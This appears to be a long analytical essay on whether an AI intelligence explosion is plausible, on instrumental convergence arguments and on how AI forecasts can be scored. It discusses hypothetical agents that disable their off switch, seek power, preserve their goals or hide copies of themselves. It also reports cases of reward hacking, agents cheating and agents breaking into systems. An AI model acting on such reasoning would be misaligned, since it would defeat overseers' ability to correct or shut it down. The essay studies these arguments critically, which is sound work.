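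Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. He says that replacing human researchers with AI would not change this, because the difficulty is in the problems themselves.

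A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, replies that progress can accelerate even if each doubling of capability is harder than the last, as it does in the standard model when r is above 1. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, but also doubles the rate at which AI can do research, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last.

Thorstad's own example of computer chips illustrates the reply. Keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Doubling every two years over that period would have multiplied a chip's capacity by about three million. If chips could have done research in proportion to their capacity, the supply of research effort would have grown far faster than the amount needed. The objection is stronger for AI software, where estimates of the returns to research effort are close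 to the dividing line.

Chips could not do research in proportion to their capacity, which Thorstad raises as a separate objection. In the 50 years to 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance.

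This undermines an argument by Nick Bostrom, who proposed that

rate of improvement = design effort / difficulty

If people apply constant effort and a system still doubles in capability every 18 months, the difficulty of improving it must be falling in proportion to 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. Once the system supplies the effort itself, effort rises in proportion to I, so the rate of improvement becomes proportional to I², which gives hyperbolic growth. Bostrom took the doubling time roughly from Moore's law combined with better software. But the effort behind Moore's law was not constant, and, as Thorstad points out, chip capacity is a poor measure of the ability to design AI. The second objection is more serious, because the chip figures show that growth in effort would not by itself have prevented an acceleration.

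The evidence from games is weaker than it looks because the usual rating scale is logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a measure that has grown exponentially, and METR's time horizon, which first appeared the year after his paper, is a reasonable candidate. If it doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year. Each year, training compute has grown four- to fivefold and better algorithms have made it roughly three times as effective, so effective compute has grown 12- to 15-fold. At that rate, the horizon has grown more slowly than effective compute, as Thorstad would expect, but still exponentially. Proportionality depends on whether a system with twice the time horizon is also twice as good at designing AI, which these growth rates don't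 show.

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks mainly challenges the words "soon after", because any step that developers can't speed up limits how fast the whole process can go. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment suggests one possible bottleneck, since the agents did all the engineering but used poor judgement about what to test. But METR saw nothing at Anthropic that would prevent further progress in the next year. Even with a bottleneck, progress could become much faster than it is today.

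Thorstad also argues that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so people should give the singularity hypothesis a low probability until its supporters produce some. The same commenter replies that if long-run economic growth has been hyperbolic, a future acceleration would continue an old pattern. That would make a large acceleration less extraordinary, but it wouldn't show that AI research will cause one. Nobody has settled whether one accelerating curve describes economic history better than a few separate jumps.

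### How much growth does the conclusion need?

Part of the dispute is about how much growth an intelligence explosion requires. The hypothesis that Thorstad rejects requires accelerating growth until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In the comments on *Summary*, one reader asks why growth has to be sustained, since people would lose control of their future once they were no longer the most intelligent agents. The reply is that brief acceleration would be more like population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a fundamental break in history.

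Each could be right about the conclusion they have in mind. Years of AI progress could fit into months without producing anything as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. Thorstad says that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge. His objections are therefore much stronger against Chalmers's superintelligence than against a tenfold speed-up that lasts a year or two. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly defends the argument only in part, treating the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable but rapid changes that matter for safety as credible.

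El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues from the historical record instead. He writes that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement in the sixty years since Good's paper, and that every experiment designed to produce it has levelled off after one or two cycles. People also invented all the main advances in AI design from 2023 to 2025.

This is good evidence that an explosion had not begun by November 2025. It is weaker evidence against amplification, which concerns what would happen after AI had surpassed the best human designers. No such AI existed, so nobody had tested the premise. El Louadi also points out that yearly gains on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But gains on any exam shrink as scores approach the maximum, even if the returns to research aren't falling. METR's evidence from Anthropic is newer and suggests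 that AI now contributes to faster progress, though it doesn't show that the acceleration will sustain itself.

### What physical law permits

Deduction from physical law can establish some facts about future technology more securely. The nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler uses the term exploratory engineering for designing machines that nobody can yet build and checking them against established science. The designer doesn't have to make the machine cheap or competitive, and can allow large margins for error. If the calculations are right, a machine that performs at least as well as the design is possible.

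The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for space travel in 1903. His rocket equation is

change in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second. The rocket's starting mass must therefore be about 8.5 times its final mass, so about 88% of the starting mass must be hydrogen and oxygen. Building such a rocket is difficult but not impossible. This calculation did not show that anyone would reach orbit, or that it would first happen in 1957. Similarly, Drexler published detailed designs for molecular machines in 1992, but nobody has built them.

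Luke Muehlhauser and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard recommended the same approach for AI in 2014. One way is to study mathematical models of ideal agents before anyone can build something similar. Results from such models are less secure than Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculation, because some of the models assume unlimited computing power and a real system might behave differently. Erdil's argument from the human brain is closer to Tsiolkovsky's, since it also shows that something is possible but not when it will happen.

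Physics can also set upper limits. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit can be in either of two states, and erasing it leaves only one. The lost information has to reappear as disorder in the surroundings, which requires releasing at least this much heat:

E = k · T · ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules for each bit. A computer that uses one gigawatt, or 10⁹ joules a second, can therefore erase at most about 3.5×10²⁹ bits a second.

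Suppose each arithmetic operation in an AI system erases 1,000 bits. One gigawatt would then allow about 3.5×10²⁶ operations a second. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so this would be enough for 350 billion brains. A one-gigawatt data centre with recent AI chips performs very roughly 10²¹ operations a second, so the limit leaves room for a roughly 350,000-fold improvement, or just over 18 doublings.

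In Solomonoff's model, computer speed becomes infinite after four years, and eighteen doublings would be complete about eight minutes before then. Landauer's limit would prevent speed from becoming infinite but would leave almost all of the explosion unaffected. Ord finds that such an infinity is possible only if generation times shrink rapidly towards zero. A minimum generation time of, say, a month would interrupt Solomonoff's sequence well before Landauer's limit did.

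The limit is also less strict than it appears, because it applies to erasing bits, and a computer could in principle do much of its work reversibly, without erasing them. Better algorithms can get more from each operation. A company could also use more than one gigawatt, and the sunlight that reaches Earth carries about 170 million gigawatts. Cooling the computer would reduce the energy each erasure needs, but on Earth, running the refrigerator would cancel the saving.

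Thorstad's physical objections concern much closer obstacles, which could slow progress within years. Chips overheat if engineers push too much power through them, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But these are facts about present technology, and people might find a way round any of them, so we need evidence to judge their effect and cannot deduce it from the laws of physics.

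Some researchers have looked for a limit on intelligence itself. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that small uncertainties grow as one predicts further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. Weather forecasts have this problem. The paper accepts that such limits are real but finds no reason to think that people are close to them. In a large forecasting tournament, superforecasters were more accurate about events 300 days away than other participants were about events 100 days away. The other participants were therefore not at the limit, and nobody knows how much further ahead a machine could predict.

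## Can the behaviour of superintelligent systems be deduced?

Proving that a superintelligent system is possible would not show what it would do. The main attempt to work this out by reasoning is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and preserving themselves. If the claim is right, people could predict some of a system's behaviour without knowing its final goal or being able to follow its plans.

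### The chess robot and the off switch

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal could still be harmful. His example was a robot built only to play and win chess. The robot can't win games while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If someone changed its goal to include draughts, it would play less chess, so it also has a reason to protect its goal. More money and computing power would improve its play. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he added that the robot would have reasons to rob banks and break into computers, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so.

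Omohundro used a theorem from economics to extend this from one robot to nearly all advanced AI. Under the theorem, an agent can lose resources for nothing unless it acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some consistent measure of success. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he described someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could travel in circles for ever without becoming better off. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove such inconsistencies and become more like the ideal agents of economic theory.

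The pressure on an agent to be consistent may be weak. Nick Bostrom pointed out that an agent loses little by being inconsistent if it doesn't expect anyone to exploit it. Omohundro also allowed for an exception when he defined drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

### Five intermediate goals

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the claim its standard form and paired it with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about calculating the digits of pi, so nobody could infer its goals from its intelligence.

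Bostrom thought people could predict some of a superintelligent system's behaviour. Competent designers would know which goal they had given it, and a digital copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives. Even people who don't know a system's design or origin can ask which intermediate goals would help with almost any final goal, and Bostrom listed five such intermediate goals.

| Intermediate goal | Why it usually helps | When it might not |
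|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy could do the work instead |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will work towards what it wants now | Others would make better deals with it if it changed |
| Greater intelligence | It makes better decisions | It can already get reliable advice cheaply |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | The technology costs more than it is worth |
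| More resources | It can build, calculate and defend more | Competitors already control them |

Even a modest goal could lead an agent to seek resources without limit. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that it had counted correctly, then check again. Suppose the first check raises its confidence from 99% to 99.9%, the next to 99.99% and the next to 99.999%. If the agent places no value on the resources it uses, it never has a reason to stop. But if it values the resources for each check as much as 0.05 percentage points of confidence, it stops after two checks. A small change in what the agent cares about therefore makes a large difference to its behaviour.

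### From "would be useful" to "would be done"

The argument that advanced AI would take power from people can be set out in five steps:

1. An AI agent has some final goal, which people may not know.
2. For most final goals, having more power would make success more likely.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent will recognise this.
4. The agent will therefore seek power.
5. It will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

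Between steps 3 and 4, the argument moves from what would be useful to the agent to what the agent would do. Bostrom's definition makes this move with the word "implying". *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) makes it with the word "should", in saying that the chess robot should try to keep itself from being turned off. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the move needs a separate defence because agents usually have several goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

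A simple model shows what is missing. Suppose that completing a task is worth V to an agent. Its chance of success is p₀ if it leaves its off switch alone and p₁ if it disables the switch. Let w be the weight the agent gives to whatever is wrong with disabling it. The agent will disable the switch only if

(p₁ − p₀) · V > w

Step 2 establishes only that disabling the switch raises the chance of success from p₀ to a higher p₁. If V is 100 and the chance rises from 70% to 90%, the gain is 20. An agent with a w of 5 will then disable the switch and one with a w of 50 will not, although doing so would help both agents succeed. The chess robot is dangerous because its w is zero, so any gain is enough for it to disable the switch.

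Greater intelligence could raise p₁ by making drastic plans more likely to work, which is a good reason to worry about agents that hold back only because they expect to fail. But the gain can never exceed V, so an agent whose w is greater than V would leave the switch alone however capable it became. To predict the agent's behaviour, people need to know V and w, and they cannot deduce either from the fact that power is useful.

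Even the claim that p₁ is greater than p₀ depends on what would happen if the agent left the switch alone. If an identical copy would finish the task, disabling the switch might gain the agent nothing. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues more generally that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

### A theorem about keeping options open

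Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to give the argument a mathematical basis. They wanted to know whether concerns about power-seeking came only from imagining that machines have human instincts. Their model is a decision graph, a set of states connected by the actions an agent can take. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

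Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to Off, where it remains forever. The other leads to a room with exits to three final states, A, B and C. The agent cares about its average reward over a very long time, so only the final state matters.

There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. Off gets the highest reward in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18, so entering the room is best for three-quarters of these reward functions. If the room had 99 exits, entering it would be best for 99% of the reward functions.

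The proof of the general result swaps two rewards. For any reward function under which Off is best, swapping the rewards of Off and A makes A best, so the agent should enter the room. Each reward function that favours Off therefore has its own partner that favours the room, so at least half must favour the room. This works for any four reward values. The full theorem covers larger graphs in which the final states available through one option include a copy of those available through the other.

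Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later strengthened the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). For the example graph in the original paper, they raised the lower bound from half to three-quarters. They also suggested that, in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the player's best choice.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power as the average reward it could obtain across many possible goals if it pursued each one optimally. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent in Off can expect 1/2, while an agent in the room can expect 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. Entering the room therefore gives the agent more power in this sense.

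Agents don't always do best by seeking such power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action gives the agent more power but is a detour for most goals. With random rewards, the action that gives less power is optimal two-thirds of the time. So even within the model, an agent won't necessarily take every opportunity to gain power.

### Most reward functions are not most trained systems

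The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent behaves optimally. An optimal lottery player would always buy the winning ticket, which no real player knows how to do.
- The graph has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which state it is in.
- In the version about final states, the agent cares about the very long run. If it cared only about the next step, the number of exits from the room would make no difference.
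- The options are similar enough for one set to contain a copy of the other. Irregular random events can prevent this.
- Every rearrangement of the rewards counts equally.

The last assumption is the main obstacle to applying the theorem to real AI, because developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling numbers. Suppose a company trains 100 agents to switch themselves off when asked, and 95 learn to do so. In the graph with four final states, only a quarter of the reward functions favour Off, but 95% of the trained agents would choose it. Training could also go badly, so that more than three quarters of the agents avoid Off. The theorem can't be used to predict which outcome will occur because it doesn't account for training.

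Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they think it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

The theorem also doesn't get from step 4 to step 5, because it includes no people for the agent to disempower. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad objects that an agent could seek power in their sense in order to help humanity or save the whales. Preventing its own shutdown is also a much smaller aim for an agent than permanently controlling everyone who might shut it down.

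### What would random desires lead to?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study an imagined superintelligent agent, Sia, whose basic desires are picked at random. He asked which choices she would be more likely to make than chance alone would suggest. He found that Sia tends to prefer choices that leave less to luck, choices that keep her desires as they are, and choices that give her more choices later. Of the intermediate goals on Bostrom's list, he found a bias only towards keeping her desires.

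These biases can be very small. Suppose Sia can have outcome A for certain, have outcome B for certain, or toss a coin that gives her C or D. The value she places on each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. She chooses the coin toss about 29% of the time and each certain outcome about 35%, whereas without bias she would choose each option a third of the time. She chooses the coin toss less often because its expected value is the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be extremely high than a single random number.

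Gallow uses "bias" to mean only that Sia chooses an option with a probability above 1/N, where N is the number of options. If she has 1,000 options, a bias could raise the probability of one of them from 0.1% to 0.2%, which would still leave it very unlikely. He found no general bias towards survival because random desires can be about worlds without Sia, just as some people wish they had never been born.

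A defender of Bostrom could reply that some actions might leave Sia with far more later choices than others. Suppose she could bring about any of 1,000 outcomes if she first developed a new technology, but only ten others if she didn't. If her desires are random, her favourite outcome will require the technology about 99% of the time, so Gallow's third bias would be very strong. The reply is correct for that example, but its strength depends on how one divides the future into outcomes and on treating each as equally likely to be Sia's favourite.

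Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent has to preserve its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that it doesn't, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to do what its current goals require. One reply is that the agent still has the goal while deciding whether to allow the change, and can foresee that it will stop pursuing it. Gallow's result is compatible with either view, since he claims only that Sia is somewhat more likely not to want her desires changed.

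### Counting sheep

Thorstad's Dreamland example shows how much these arguments depend on counting final states. An engineer replaces Off with Dreamland, a sealed region of 97 states, in each of which the agent harmlessly counts sheep in a slightly different way. Together with A, B and C, this makes 100 final states, so by the same calculation as before, 97% of reward functions favour entering Dreamland and never leaving.

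If the calculation predicts behaviour, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. A defender will probably answer that no sensible agent would care about the differences between the 97 states. Thorstad sympathises with this answer but points out that it abandons the method that made shutdown look unattractive. If 97 states can count as one, the number of states available elsewhere isn't a reliable guide to behaviour either.

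A better reply is to count goals differently. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* calls a strategy convergent if it would serve most goals that someone could describe briefly, such as making paperclips or keeping a button pressed. Few brief descriptions would favour one way of counting sheep over another, so adding states to Dreamland would make little difference. This seems closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. But it replaces a theorem with a judgement about which goals are simple, and it doesn't show that training produces simple goals at random.

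Thorstad's deeper objection is that the share of possible rearrangements of an agent's values that would lead to harm doesn't show how likely the agent is to do harm. He values helping an old lady across the road far more than robbing her, and someone with those two values swapped would rob her. He doesn't think this makes him lucky not to be a robber, because he could not easily have ended up with the swapped values. If blackmail and murder are added to the things he could do to her, most rearrangements of his values favour a crime, but he is hardly more likely to commit one. He argues that the same is true of a superintelligence with a reasonable ability to learn about morality.

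Supporters can try to include training in the mathematics. In a forum discussion, Elstner accepts that Turner's results concern a collection of possible agents, but points to work by Victoria Krakovna that extends them towards particular trained agents. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), she and János Kramár assume that an agent learns one of the goals consistent with its training rewards. Many goals could fit those rewards but differ in a new situation, where the agent might avoid being shut down. The paper addresses the right question, but its result still depends on how likely training is to produce each goal, which people have to find out by studying trained systems.

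Many of Turner and colleagues' agents would avoid Off because they can't achieve their goals there, even though they have no instincts. The theorems therefore answer a common argument against worrying, which is that a machine wouldn't resist being switched off because it lacks the survival instinct that evolution gave animals.

### Is the end easier to predict than the path?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a much stronger prediction in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would defeat people, but they say the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it.

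Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to an ice cube in hot water. Anyone can predict that the ice will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. A physicist can also calculate that 20 grams of ice at 0°C and 200 grams of water at 80°C will settle at about 65°C, ignoring heat lost to the glass and the air. They also compare it to predicting the winner of a chess game without knowing the moves.

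These analogies show that some end points are easier to predict than the paths to them. Whether this is true of AI depends on whether people know enough about the process. Physicists have measured how much heat it takes to melt ice. They also have good reason to count arrangements of molecules, because collisions mix the molecules so thoroughly that the starting arrangement soon stops mattering. Nearly all the reachable arrangements are liquid water. Counting possible goals for an AI would be informative if training produced goals as indiscriminately. But developers select the data, test the results and change their methods when they dislike what they see, so the starting point and the path could both affect the end.

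To support their premise about goals, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't be sure what goals a modern AI system has learned, because they train it until it performs well rather than writing its goals directly. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. They expect AI systems to end up with similarly unintended goals, few of which would be best served by keeping people alive.

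Small experiments support the first part of this argument. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when there were many keys.

Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but doubts that they would become catastrophic. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would have an unintended goal but be harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people (w far too low in the off-switch model) or value something else so much that it outweighed everything (V far too high). Thorstad also notes that the agents in these experiments were very simple. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours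 to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is good evidence that language models understand instructions better than the agent with the bucket did. It is weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do while working alone for weeks on a difficult goal. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why breaking in was wrong. In Genewein and colleagues' simulated mathematics conference, some agents cheated while others tried to report them. Training evidently doesn't give every system the same disposition, and nobody can tell from these cases which one would be usual among superintelligences.

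The outcome may also depend on the path because people can respond to what they see. Someone can put the glass of ice in a freezer, and developers might find better ways to shape an AI system's goals or decide not to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this, since they wrote the book to persuade governments to stop development. They forecast what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, so assessing the forecast requires evidence about what those methods produce.

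### Predictions with conditions attached

People can deduce more once they specify an agent's goal and its options. Suppose one agent has to summarise a document by noon and cares about nothing after that, while another has to increase a company's profits for as long as it can. The first agent gains nothing by preventing a shutdown at one o'clock. The second gains more time to increase profits, so it will probably try to prevent the shutdown if it sees a way that is likely to work and gives little weight to the owner's wishes. People can predict this without understanding the second agent's business plans.

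The agent's designers could change the prediction by changing one of the conditions, for example by training it to value following shutdown orders more than profits. They would then have to test whether the training had worked. Some final goals conflict with the usual intermediate ones. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

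Predictions of this kind don't include dates, because the argument doesn't depend on when someone builds the agent. They don't include probabilities for real systems either, since the three-quarters in the decision graph is a share of reward functions and would change if someone drew another exit. They also don't identify particular acts. Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might pursue even a predictable intermediate goal in ways that hadn't occurred to people, perhaps using undiscovered physics. The owner of the profit-seeking agent could reasonably expect it to resist being switched off without knowing whether it would hide a copy of itself, persuade an employee to help or do something else.

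## How can forecasts be scored and used if the answer comes too late?

Deductions about advanced AI don't include dates or probabilities, so governments and companies still have to get those from forecasters. They usually decide which forecasters to trust by comparing past forecasts with what happened. This works for elections, but nobody can check a forecast of transformative AI until it is too late to use the result.

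### Why ordinary scoring fails

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, because a forecaster who believes the chance is p but reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

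A Brier score becomes informative only after many questions have resolved, and the arrival of transformative AI would resolve just one. If one forecaster gave it a 90% chance and another 60%, its arrival would favour the first by odds of only 1.5 to 1. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026). They point out that accuracy on short, well-defined questions may not carry over to AGI. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked and revised it.

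Forecasters can predict benchmark scores instead, but leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. A question about the best score in 2032 may never get a useful answer if developers have stopped running the benchmark by then.

Prediction markets have a different problem, because bettors have to tie up their money until a question resolves. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2050 if AGI has arrived, and savers can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Even someone certain of winning should pay no more than about 39 cents for it today, so a price read as a probability would be at most about 39%. A market could correct this by paying interest on the stakes, but that wouldn't fix bets on human extinction. Nobody could collect on those, so their price would be close to zero whatever traders believed.

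Forecasts can also change what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which chip companies adopted as a shared plan and then worked to fulfil. A warning can instead prevent what it predicts. If governments halt AI development because of a forecast of disaster in 2028 and no disaster follows, the forecast gets a bad Brier score, even if it was right about what would otherwise have happened.

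### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to score forecasts without knowing the outcome. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and divides them into two teams. Each forecaster's prize depends on the squared distance between their forecast and the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

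However, forecasters can agree without making an effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If they win a prize only by agreeing, any of these answers is stable once they all give it, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one forecaster whom the others know will always do the work. The others must then do the work too to match that forecaster's answer.

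Forecasters might also ignore information they think the other team doesn't have. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for the end of that month. The Brier group could win prizes for good Brier scores, and the reciprocal group could win them for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly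 worse than the Brier group.

This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder. But the participants were predicting a group more skilled than themselves, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that this gives them a stronger reason to be truthful than predicting their equals would. Nobody has identified a group that is especially skilled at predicting AGI. The questions also resolved within weeks, and the participants had plenty of recent data to base their answers on.

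Reciprocal scoring's most serious weakness is that it can reward a mistake that everyone shares. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the score that AI later reached on the MATH benchmark. A superforecaster who had said 60% would have received a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.82 for one who said 9.3% (lower is better). Under reciprocal scoring, if the other team's median was also 9.3%, the forecaster who said 9.3% would have received a perfect score, while the more accurate one who said 60% would have received a penalty of 0.26.

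Karger and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's information is centred on the true answer and that forecasters' errors are independent, so it excludes cases where they share a bias. Recent forecasts of AI benchmarks were mostly wrong in the same direction, so neither assumption is safe here. Reciprocal scoring can show what careful forecasters believe when they have a reason to think hard, but not whether they are right.

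Ordinary forecasting sites can reward conformity too. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) discusses Metaculus, where users earn points for their forecasts. One of the paper's authors, who ranked in the site's top 50, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median forecast on every question.

### Questions that resolve sooner

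Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, which can show who is accurate while there is still time to use the information. To learn about the long run from these milestones, a forecaster also has to know how strongly they are connected to long-run outcomes.

Suppose someone gives transformative AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. The short-run indicator is whether AI leads more than half of a major company's research by the end of 2027. The forecaster thinks this has an 80% chance of happening if transformative AI is coming by 2035 and a 30% chance if it isn't. If it happens, Bayes' rule gives

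(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.45

or about 53%. If it doesn't happen, the same rule gives about 11%.

Someone else might start from the same 30% but think the indicator has a 60% chance of happening if transformative AI is coming and a 50% chance if it isn't. After the same observation, this person should move only to 34%. Both people might have predicted the indicator equally well, and its result can't show which of them was right about how it relates to transformative AI. Scores on short-run questions therefore measure short-run accuracy. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, that accuracy was almost unrelated to beliefs about long-term risks.

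*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) suggests also scoring forecasters on how well they predict other people's judgements, including how informative others think a question would be. That could help organisers choose better indicators, though forecasters might all overrate the same one.

Conditional questions can also mislead people about causes. Karger and colleagues give the example of asking how many people COVID-19 would kill with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster could predict more deaths with a mandate while believing that mandates save lives. Similarly, forecasters might give a higher chance of disaster if governments order a pause in AI development, because governments would be most likely to order one after something alarming had happened.

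Karger and colleagues instead ask what would happen if a policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe the answer for a policy that governments don't adopt, so the researchers use reciprocal scoring. During the pandemic, two teams of 12 skilled forecasters used it to estimate the effects of different policies. The teams largely agreed, but because they were competing to agree, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. Karger and colleagues rely more on the recommendations still looking sensible in hindsight.

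### Do interest rates contain a forecast?

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking for a forecast in financial markets, an idea they later developed in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People have less reason to save if they expect AI to kill them soon or make them much richer, and in the second case they also have more reason to borrow. Either way, borrowers have to offer lenders more, so real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise before transformative AI arrives.

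A standard equation from economics makes the reasoning more precise:

real interest rate = ρ + x + θ · g

Here ρ is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, θ is how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer, g is the expected growth of consumption, and x is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and x is zero, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. With 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, the rate would be 8%.

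Chow and colleagues' main evidence was that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Their argument applies to both aligned and dangerous AI, because either should raise rates.

Low long-term interest rates are evidence against near-certainty of transformative AI, but weaker evidence against a modest chance of it. Suppose there is a chance p that, by the time a bond matures, its repayment will be worth almost nothing to its owner, because everyone is either dead or so rich that a little more money hardly matters. A buyer should then pay up to a fraction p less for the bond. Over T years, the lower price adds at most −ln(1 − p)/T to the yearly return.

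| Chance of transformation before the bond matures | Most it adds to a 10-year rate | Most it adds to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 percentage points | 0.4 percentage points |
| 50% | 6.9 percentage points | 2.3 percentage points |
| 90% | 23 percentage points | 7.7 percentage points |

A 10% chance might therefore barely show in a 30-year rate, which also moves for many other reasons. The test has become more useful as the forecast dates have moved closer. Some forecasters in 2026 expect a superhuman AI researcher within about a year, so the ten-year rate is now the more useful one. A ten-year real rate of 2% or 3% would be hard to reconcile with investors seeing a 50% chance of transformation within ten years, but easily consistent with their seeing a 10% chance.

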